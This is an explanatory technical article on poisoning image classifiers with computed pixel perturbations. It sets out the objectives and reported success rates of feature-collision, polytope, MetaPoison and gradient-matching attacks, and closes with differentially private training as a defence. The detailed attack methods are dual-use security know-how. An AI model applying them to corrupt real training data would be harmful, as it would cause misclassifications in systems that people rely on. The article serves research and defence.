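# Poisoning image classifiers with computed perturbations: how the attacks work and how they are detected

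## How an image classifier learns, and where an attacker can alter its data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or adds training pictures so that the finished classifier gives the answers they want. In most attacks covered here, the attacker computes a small change to the pixel values, called a perturbation, using the same mathematics that trains the classifier. The change is usually kept too small for a person to notice.

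Attackers can alter training data without breaking into a system. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that training pictures often come from the open web, a website's users or academic collections built from social media. Outsiders can contribute to all of these.

### From pixels to a class

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for experiments, has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures of this size, divided into ten classes. ImageNet is far larger, with more detailed photographs in many more classes, and researchers use it to check whether a method still works at a more realistic scale.

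A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Just before the end of the network, the picture is represented by a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called its features. Each such list is a point in "feature space". Several attacks exploit the fact that two pictures can be close together in feature space but look quite different to a person.

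The final layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class, so a classifier with ten classes produces ten scores. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

### Training

The weights in those sums start out random. To improve them, the training procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training loss is the average over all $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

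$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $F$ for the network.

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L(\theta)$, holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction,

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

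with $\alpha_k$ as the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of images, often with random crops and mirror flips, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch.

A training image influences the finished classifier only through the gradients it contributes. An attacker who changes the image's pixels changes those gradients, and therefore the weights, without altering the training code or the machine that runs it. An attacker can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change an image to raise or lower any score. Attacks on training data and attacks on a finished classifier both use this second gradient, which is one reason people confuse the two.

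Gradient descent trains a classifier to use any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is relevant to the task. The Next Web's *What is machine learning data poisoning?* (2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that treated ruler markings as a sign of melanoma because most of its training pictures of malignant lesions had a ruler in them. An attacker can deliberately introduce the kind of correlation that arose by accident in that dataset.

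The attacker's task depends heavily on how much of the network the victim trains. Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts all of them. In transfer learning, the victim adapts a network already trained on other pictures. The simplest version freezes everything except a new final layer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, test attacks in both settings. For training from scratch, they use CIFAR-10. For transfer learning, they freeze a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection, and fit a new final layer to 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class, 2,500 in all.

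An attacker who has a copy of the frozen network can compute each picture's exact position in feature space and is uncertain only about the last layer's weights. Training from scratch produces new features, partly from the poisoned images, so a calculation made on one network may fail on another. Geiping and colleagues report that attacks designed for nearly fixed features lose much of their effect when the victim trains from scratch. A success rate from a transfer-learning experiment therefore does not measure how well poisoning works in general.

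### What a bound of 8 out of 255 allows

Most experiments limit the attacker with a perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. If $\Delta_j$ is the change to the $j$-th pixel value, the condition is $\max_j|\Delta_j|\le\varepsilon$, called an $\ell_\infty$ bound. With $\varepsilon=8$, a mid-grey value of 128 may become anything from 120 to 136. A change of 8 is about 3 per cent of the full range and is hard to see against the texture of a photograph.

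The limit is looser than it sounds because it applies to each number separately. An attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once, each by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives up to about $10^{3780}$ possible perturbations. Suppose that a score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of equal size. If the attacker shifts every value by 8 in whichever direction raises the score, the small contributions add up, and the score moves about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as it typically would if the signs were random. In a real network, the gradient with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. This is why a computed perturbation can change a prediction that random noise of the same strength leaves unchanged.

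### Which images the attacker touches

Attacks on classifiers divide most usefully by the images that the attacker must be able to alter.

| Attack | Training images | Images shown later | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | altered | untouched | the attacker's class for one chosen image |
| Availability attack | altered | untouched | lower accuracy in general |
| Backdoor | altered | carry the trigger | the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present |
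| Adversarial example | untouched | altered | a wrong class for the altered image |

Geiping and colleagues illustrate targeted poisoning with a system that classifies luggage as safe or unsafe. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass. They cannot edit the scanner's picture of it, but they can add slightly altered pictures to the training set. The trained system does well on every routine test but classifies that bag as safe. An availability attack has the cruder aim of making the classifier worse for everybody.

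In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and must later add it to every image they want misclassified. This takes extra work, but the attacker does not have to choose those images in advance. Making an adversarial example requires no access to the training data, and inspecting that data cannot reveal the attack.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy first divides attacks by stage. Poisoning happens during training, and "evasion", its term for the use of adversarial examples, happens once the model is in use. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, and the taxonomy describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test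 data. It also has a category, model poisoning, for attackers who alter the model's weights directly rather than altering pictures.

People sometimes use "poisoning" for all of this, even in technical writing. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) credits NIST with a definition that covers "training or inference data", but NIST's glossary mentions only training data. The wording may reflect the paper's subject, a language model that looks things up in a database while it answers. An attacker who corrupts the database changes the answers without changing any weights. It is hard to say how common the loose usage is in the press. The Economist's *Digital poisons* reserves the word for training data, and Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish regional newspaper, explicitly separates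 poisoning from attacks on a running system.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the architecture (how many layers of what kind, and how they connect) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and can at most send the model images and read its outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows which detector is in place and designs the attack to evade it. The taxonomy counts this as white-box knowledge.

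Papers use the terms "white-box" and "gray-box" loosely, so each experiment's assumptions need checking. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes a white-box attacker who knows every weight at every step of training. Xu and colleagues also call their attacker white-box, but theirs knows only the clean training set, the architecture and the training scheme. They then test the attacks on models trained from scratch with eight new random initialisations. The gray-box attacker of Geiping and colleagues knows the architecture but not the initial weights, the batches or the random crops. An attacker who knows less than this can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, compute the poison on it and hope that the poison also works on the target model. Xu and colleagues note that success drops severely in that case. They still assume white-box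 knowledge because a defender wants to know the worst case.

Control is a separate matter from knowledge, and it has three parts.

- *Images.* The attacker may be able to change existing pictures within a bound, or to replace them with anything at all.
- *Labels.* In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a backdoor method, the attacker adds a perturbation to each selected image and also changes its label to the target class. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, or chooses not to, and every altered picture keeps the label a human would give it. This is the realistic case when somebody else does the labelling, and it means that a reviewer who compares pictures with labels finds nothing wrong.
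- *Share.* The poison budget is the number or fraction of training images under the attacker's control. On CIFAR-10 a budget of 1 per cent is 500 pictures, and 0.1 per cent is 50.

Papers use the letter $\varepsilon$ for either the budget or the perturbation bound, which makes the two easier to confuse. Geiping and colleagues use $\varepsilon=8$ as a limit on pixel changes, while Xu and colleagues use $\varepsilon=1\%$ as a share of the training set.

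### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues stress that this is stricter than counting any wrong answer, because an attempt fails if the attacker wants "dog" and the model answers "truck". What counts as an attempt depends on the attack, so the rates for targeted poisoning and backdoors do not measure the same thing. In targeted poisoning, an attempt is one complete training run, scored on one image, so a rate based on eight runs can only move in steps of 12.5 percentage points. For a backdoor, researchers train once and count over many test images that carry the trigger, so the rate can move in much smaller steps.

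Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. An availability attack succeeds by lowering it. Attackers who use targeted or backdoor attacks try to leave it unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that a model with a backdoor may keep strong clean accuracy, so high clean accuracy does not show that the training data was sound.

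A detector's detection rate is the share of altered images (or backdoored models) that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Most detectors give each image or model a suspicion score, and the user picks the threshold for flagging it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

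A detector's detection rate and false positive rate mean little without the poison budget. If 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, a detector with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent flags 475 poisoned pictures and 2,475 clean ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable to a defender who simply discards every flagged picture, but it is a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied them.

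### From spam filters to deep networks

The first evasion and poisoning attacks targeted defenses against spam and computer worms, not image classifiers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers showed in 2004 that spammers could evade simple filters by altering their messages. The first known poisoning attack followed in 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2008 another group poisoned a spam filter with junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, and after training on it, the filter began to block legitimate mail.

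*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the use of gradients to compute poisoned training data. In its basic form, a support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary whose position depends on a limited number of training points near it or on the wrong side of it. The attack copies an image from one class, say a handwritten 7, and labels it as the other, a 1. It then computes how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error on a separate set of images, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, updates the classifier and repeats. Over many steps, the foot of the 7 straightens to resemble a 1.

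In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, a single computed image raised the error on pairs of digits from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. The training sets held only 100 images, so one image was about 1 per cent of the data, and the results varied considerably between runs. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they called generally unrealistic. Still, the computed image raised the error far more than the mislabelled copy it started from.

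Their calculation works because the best boundary shifts smoothly and predictably as the attack image changes. But for a deep network, an exact answer would require tracing the effect of each pixel through the entire course of training. Geiping and colleagues describe this bilevel problem (one optimisation nested inside another) as intractable. Researchers first turned to attacks on networks that were already trained, and in 2013 two groups independently published gradient methods for making adversarial examples. Later poisoning attacks on deep image classifiers avoided the exact calculation. BadNets, the backdoor attack that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, needed only a small patch and a changed label, with no optimisation of the images. Poison Frogs, by Shafahi and colleagues in 2018, kept the labels correct and worked best against transfer learning. By 2020 Geiping and colleagues could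 make a network trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassify a chosen picture by altering 0.1 per cent of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8.

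## Altered training images that make one chosen image misclassified

In a clean-label attack, an attacker who wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a bird as a dog computes small changes to correctly labeled pictures of dogs, so that a network trained on the altered pictures will also classify the bird as a dog. The literature calls the bird photograph the target and the altered dog pictures the poisons. Adding the bird photograph to the training set with the label "dog" would usually work too, because deep networks can fit almost any training data, including wrong labels. However, anyone who compared the pictures with their labels would notice the mislabeled bird.

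### One optimisation inside another

Write $x^t$ for the target and $y^{\text{adv}}$ for the label the attacker wants it to get. The attacker controls the first $P$ of the $N$ training images and adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to the $i$-th. Geiping and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

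where no entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size and $\Delta_i=0$ for every image outside the attacker's share. The right-hand part is ordinary training on the altered set. The left-hand part is the attacker's loss, written $A(\theta)$ below, which is small when the trained network gives the target the wrong label that the attacker chose. This is the bilevel problem in full.

To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how $A$ changes with each pixel of each poison. The chain rule splits this into how $A$ changes with the final weights and how the final weights change with the pixels. The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second is hard to compute because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an exact calculation has to run back through every step, and rounding errors grow along the way. In *MetaPoison* (2020),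 Huang, Geiping and colleagues put the number of steps at about 100,000 for their CIFAR-10 networks. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues traced 60 to 200 steps for deep networks, had little success, and concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other kinds of classifier.

Even an exact derivative would describe only one training run. The victim starts from different random weights and draws the images in a different order, so poisons tuned to the attacker's run may have no effect in the victim's. The attacker therefore needs an approximation that takes little compute and also works for unseen training runs. The main attacks differ in what they substitute for the inner problem.

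### Colliding with the target in feature space

The simplest substitute leaves training out of the calculation altogether. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, considered transfer learning with a frozen network. The attacker has a copy of the network, and so knows the function $\phi$ that turns a picture into its features. They pick a base image $b$ from the class they want the target to join, and compute the poison

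$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size $\lambda$ on the first term to get an intermediate image $\hat{x}$, then takes a weighted average of $\hat{x}$ and the base image $b$, $x=(\hat{x}+\lambda\beta b)/(1+\lambda\beta)$.

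The altered image might look like a dog but have the features of a particular fish image. A labeller calls it a dog. When the victim trains the final layer, the boundary between the classes has to move until the altered image falls on the dog side. The fish image has almost the same features, so it is also classified as a dog, although it was never in the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, by retraining its final layer to tell dogs from fish with 900 pictures of each. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding a single poison image each time, and every attack succeeded. The retrained classifier gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6 per cent, while its accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5 per cent. The attack still succeeded every time when they replaced the penalty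 on pixel changes with a hard limit of 2 out of 255. One poison image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch.

I would not assume that the 100 per cent success rate holds in other settings, and neither would the researchers who reported it, because the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801).

 

If the final layer has more weights than there are training images, and no image is duplicated, some setting of the weights fits every training image, including the poison. If there are many more images than weights, the trained layer might not fit the poison, and the target image would then keep its original classification.

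### Why retraining the features undoes the collision

The attack depends on the network's features staying the same during retraining. Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network after adding one poison, a frog image altered to have the features of a chosen airplane image. Before retraining, the two images overlapped in feature space. Afterwards, the frog was grouped with the other frogs, while the airplane remained with the other airplanes and the decision boundary had barely moved.

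The poison's faint pattern exploits a flaw in the early layers, which map this frog to a region of feature space where airplanes belong. Training on the picture with the label "frog" produces gradients that correct this flaw. In a frozen network, training can fit the poison only by moving the decision boundary. When all layers can change, training can move the poison's features instead, which leaves the target unaffected.

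To keep the poison and target close together in the network's feature space, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before computing the poison, $b\leftarrow\gamma x^t+(1-\gamma)b$, with an opacity $\gamma$ of up to 0.3. They also used many poisons made from different base images, so that the network could not easily learn features that separate all of them from the target. With 50 such poisons, about 60 per cent of attempts to pass off a bird as a dog succeeded. For airplanes passed off as frogs, the rate was 53 per cent with randomly chosen targets and 70 per cent with the airplanes that the clean network recognised least confidently. In these runs, the poisons moved the target's features across the decision boundary, which still hardly rotated.

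These rates need two qualifications. First, a blend of 30 per cent can shift a pixel value by as much as 76, far beyond the bound of 8 in most later work, and a faint image of the target is visible in some of the pictures. Second, the victim's network started from trained weights and was trained for only ten more epochs. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision against networks trained from random weights, it failed at every poison budget.

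### Surrounding the target instead of hitting it

A frozen network also protects the victim somewhat if the attacker does not have a copy of it. Two networks trained on the same pictures arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that is close to the target in one may be far from it in the other. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called Convex Polytope, which places several poisons around the target to enclose a region instead of aiming at a single point.

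The attack relies on an exact result about linear classifiers, which applies because the network's final layer is one. Every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class will also put the target there if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the poisons. The result holds because a linear classifier assigns a point to the class with the highest score. Comparing one class's score with another's divides feature space along a flat boundary, so the region assigned to each class is convex and contains every weighted average of points inside it. Conversely, if the target lies outside the hull, a flat boundary can separate it from the poisons, so at least one linear classifier puts all the poisons in the class but not the target.

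The attacker trains $m$ surrogate networks with feature functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and looks for poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ that come close to surrounding the target in all of them:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{c_{sj}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_s(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{sj}\,\phi_s(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_s(x^t)\|^2},\qquad c_{sj}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{sj}=1,$$

with each poison within $\varepsilon$ of its base image. The weights $c_{sj}$ may differ from one surrogate to the next, which gives the poisons more freedom than a collision would. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random neurons at each step (a technique called dropout), so that every surrogate stood in for many slightly different networks.

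In their experiments, the victim adapted a CIFAR-10 network to 500 new pictures, including five poisoned pictures of ships. The attacker wanted a particular frog classified as a ship. When the victim retrained only the final layer, feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each of eight victim networks, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. When the victim retrained all layers, the attack almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target with poisons in the outputs of several layers at once, and the success rate rose above 60 per cent for architectures that were among the attacker's surrogates. GoogLeNet, which was built quite differently, remained hard to poison.

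Convex Polytope has a weakness in its objective: once the target is just inside the hull, the loss is zero and nothing pushes it further in. A small difference between the surrogate and the victim can then put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed all the weights at $1/k$, so that the attack aims the centre of the poisons at the target:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_s(x^t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_s(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_s(x^t)\|^2}.$$

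This also removes the search for the weights, which was the slowest part of the calculation. Against victims who retrained all layers, the best version succeeded 26.75 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope and took 98 minutes per target, compared with 1,180. To check that centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally did better when the weights were more even.

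In their other tests, three poisons succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts, five in 42.5 per cent and ten in 57.75 per cent. With five poisons, the success rate was 4.5 per cent at a perturbation bound of 0.01 and 33 per cent at 0.03, and raising the bound above 0.05 added little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.03 is about 8 out of 255. Knowledge of the training data mattered at least as much. When the surrogates and the victim's feature network had no training pictures in common, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20 and 25 per cent, even with the features frozen.

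Targeting a single photograph is also rather artificial, because an attacker who wants a camera system to misclassify a car cannot know the angle in advance. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features of five views of a car and aimed the poisons at that average. When the victim retrained only the final layer, the attack succeeded on about half of the unseen views, over 16 percentage points more than when the same number of poisons targeted one view.

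### Looking two training steps ahead

All these attacks need a trained network whose features roughly survive. MetaPoison returns to the bilevel problem and shortens it. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate with weights $\theta_0$, performs two ordinary training steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures, and asks how the pixels of the poisons affected the attacker's loss at the end:

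$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(X;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(X;\theta_1),\qquad X_p\leftarrow X_p-\eta\,\nabla_{X_p}A(\theta_2).$$

Here $X$ is the whole training set, $X_p$ the poisoned part of it, and $\eta$ the step size for the pixels. Differentiating through two steps is computationally feasible. After each update, the algorithm clips the pixels to the allowed range.

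To justify looking ahead only two training steps out of 100,000, Huang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that, under mild conditions, the approximation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the first few capture most of the gradient. They also argue that looking further ahead would fit the poisons too closely to one training run. For the same reason, they used 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, from fresh to nearly finished, and restarted each from new random weights when it reached the end. The poisons therefore had to push the victim model toward misclassifying the chosen image at whatever stage of training it encountered them.

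This produced the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and each pixel value changed by at most 8 apart from a slight colour shift, between 40 and 90 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Each rate came from ten targets, with six newly trained networks per target. Poisons computed on one architecture often worked on another, but success rates varied. Those made on ResNet20 succeeded 85 per cent of the time against VGG13, while those made on VGG13 succeeded only 26 per cent of the time against ResNet20.

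Huang and colleagues also examined where the poisons lay in feature space when a victim fine-tuned a trained network. The poisons did not overlap the target or even lie among pictures of its class, yet after training the target had still crossed the network's decision boundary. Feature collision is therefore only one way to make the target misclassified, and a defender who looks for training images suspiciously close to pictures of another class may miss the poisons.

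The method works directly from the attacker's loss, so the attacker can also change the goal. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that models would no longer classify a chosen bird as a bird, much as someone might submit doctored photographs of themselves to avoid being recognised later. The attack on the bird succeeded in all 20 models but needed a budget of 10 per cent.

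### Matching the target's gradient

Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison requires as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, and that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, uses only the direction of a single training step.

Recall that a training image affects the network solely through its gradient. If the victim trained on the mislabelled target, each step would include the gradient of $A$. The attacker cannot insert the target, but can try to make the poisons produce the same gradient while they keep their own, correct labels:

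$$\nabla_\theta A(\theta)\approx\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Gradients vary enormously in length over the course of training, so no set of poisons can satisfy this at every stage. Geiping and colleagues therefore match directions only. They take one trained clean network, hold its weights $\theta$ fixed and minimise

$$B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta A(\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta A(\theta)\big\|\ \big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\|}.$$

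The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Unlike the one for feature collision, the formula uses the weights of every layer. The only training images it uses are the poisoned ones, so the attacker does not need the rest of the training set.

The attacker picks $P$ images from the class $y^{\text{adv}}$ and gives them random perturbations within the bound. The algorithm then takes 250 steps to lower $B$, clipping the perturbations after each step. It does this from eight random starts and keeps the set of perturbations with the lowest $B$. Without the bound, the best poison would be a copy of the target, which is the crude attack from the beginning of this section.

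### A worked example

A classifier with two input pixels and no hidden layers can show the effect. It has weights $w=(1,-1)$, computes the score $s=w\cdot x$, and assigns "dog" the probability $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "bird". The target is the bird image $(1,2)$, which has a score of $1-2=-1$. The attacker wants the classifier to label it "dog".

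For any image $x$ labelled "dog", the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-(1-\sigma(s))\,x$, so a training step of size $\alpha$ adds $\alpha(1-\sigma(s))\,x$ to the weights. The attacker's gradient points along $-(1,2)$ and the dog image's gradient points along $-x$, so their alignment is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $(1,2)$. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel of one correctly labelled dog image by up to 0.5.

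| | Original dog | Altered dog |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (2, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| Its own score | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Alignment with the attacker's gradient | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Change in the weights per unit of step size | (0.36, 0.09) | (0.57, 0.38) |
| Change in the target's score per unit of step size | 0.55 | 1.32 |

The altered dog still scores above zero, so the classifier and a human agree on its label. But training on it shifts the target's score about 2.4 times as far as training on the original dog. With a step size of 1, one step on the original dog raises the target's score from −1 to −0.45, so the classifier still labels the target a bird. One step on the altered dog instead raises the score from −1 to 0.32, which changes the label to dog.

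Better alignment accounts for a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from a longer gradient, because the altered dog lies nearer the boundary, where the classifier gives the dog label a lower probability and training on the image changes the weights more. The cosine objective ignores gradient length, so an attacker who uses it gets this second gain only by chance. A real training set would also contain pictures of birds, which would train the classifier to keep labeling the target a bird, and the poisons would have to outweigh their effect.

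### When ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss

Geiping and colleagues prove a condition under which the victim's own training steps reduce $A$. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the gradient of the attacker's loss and the gradient of the full training loss $L$ at step $k$, and let $\Lambda$ be a limit on how quickly the gradient of $A$ can change as the weights move. A standard bound for smooth functions gives

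$$A(\theta_{k+1})\le A(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\|\nabla A(\theta_k)\|\,\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2\Lambda\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the progress that the attacker gets for free, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. Progress wins if

$$\alpha_k\Lambda<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla A(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|}.$$

(The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof in its appendix gives it correctly.) So the attacker's loss falls whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and the step is small enough. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step on, then by the proposition the gradient of $A$ shrinks to zero.

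This explains why the attack can work, but it guarantees little. The gradient of the attacker's loss can reach zero while the model still gives the target its true label. The proposition also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas real victims train on small random batches. Most importantly, it assumes that the gradient of the whole training set aligns with the attacker's at nearly every step, but the attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, and only at one setting of the weights.

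To test whether alignment persists, Geiping and colleagues tracked it while training a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The cosine was positive in both early on. It later turned negative in the clean network, where ordinary training worked against the attacker, but stayed positive in the poisoned one.

### How well gradient matching works

In the best-known result, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05 per cent of the ImageNet training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for each of ten targets, and the target was misclassified as intended in eight of the ten cases. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. All the poisons come from one class, and because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 0.05 per cent of the whole training set is about half of the images in that class, far more than an attacker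 would supply by posting a few photographs of dogs online.

The attack's success also depends on whether the victim trains with random crops and flips, which shift the attacker's pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16, the attack succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts without crops and flips and in 32.5 per cent with them. Geiping and colleagues then applied random crops and flips while computing the poisons, and differentiated through them, so that the perturbations had to work in any position. This raised the success rate to 91.25 per cent against victims who used crops and flips.

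Gradient matching differs from the older attacks mainly in its objective, so Geiping and colleagues could compare them by changing only the objective in their procedure. They ran MetaPoison with its own code instead. They trained every victim model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and let each attack alter at most 1 per cent of the training images.

| Objective | Six-layer network, bound 32 | ResNet-18, bound 16 |
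|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Geiping and colleagues read the two middle rows as evidence that feature-based attacks work on networks trained from scratch only if those networks are shallow. They may be right, but the perturbations were also twice as large for the shallow network, and either difference could explain the result. The MetaPoison figure for the small network comes from a run with a bound of 16 because the attack did worse at 32. On a common benchmark with a bound of 8, even gradient matching scores well below the rates shown here.

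### Targeted attacks since 2020

Later researchers still use these methods as reference points. For example, *SAGE*, a defence published in October 2026, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its three representative clean-label targeted attacks.

The choice made in *SAGE* (2026) suggests that no later attack has replaced them as the standard test, though one defence paper is weak evidence about a whole field.

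A newer attack, Infusion (Rosser and colleagues, 2026), approaches the bilevel problem through influence functions. These estimate how the finished model would differ if one training image had counted slightly more. To first order, giving image $i$ extra weight changes the attacker's loss in proportion to

$$-\nabla A(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that image and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the product of the two gradients that gradient matching tries to align. The extra factor accounts for the way the rest of the training data pushes back, so the formula estimates the effect on the final weights and not just on the next step. Koh and Liang had already used influence functions for poisoning in 2017, and succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts on the dog-and-fish task where feature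 collision later reached 100 per cent.

Infusion uses the estimates both to select training images and to perturb them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies the same technique in language models, reports that Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in vision, and that its effects fade with longer training in transformers and language models. Further training also undid the effects of feature collision.

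### Adding noise to training as a defence

All of these attacks need a small group of images to have a large effect on the weights. Differentially private training, which researchers developed to stop models from revealing individual training examples, limits that effect directly. At each step, the training procedure shortens any image's gradient $g_i$ that exceeds a maximum length $C$, averages over the batch of $m$ images and adds random noise:

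$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}g_i\,\min\big(1,\,C/\|g_i\|\big)+\text{noise}\Big).$$

No single image can then move the weights far, and the noise hides much of its effect. The defender does not have to find the poisons, which helps because filters that search for outliers in feature space do little better than chance against gradient matching. But the formal guarantee covers one image at a time and weakens as the attacker controls more images, and here hundreds of poisons may move the weights in the same direction.

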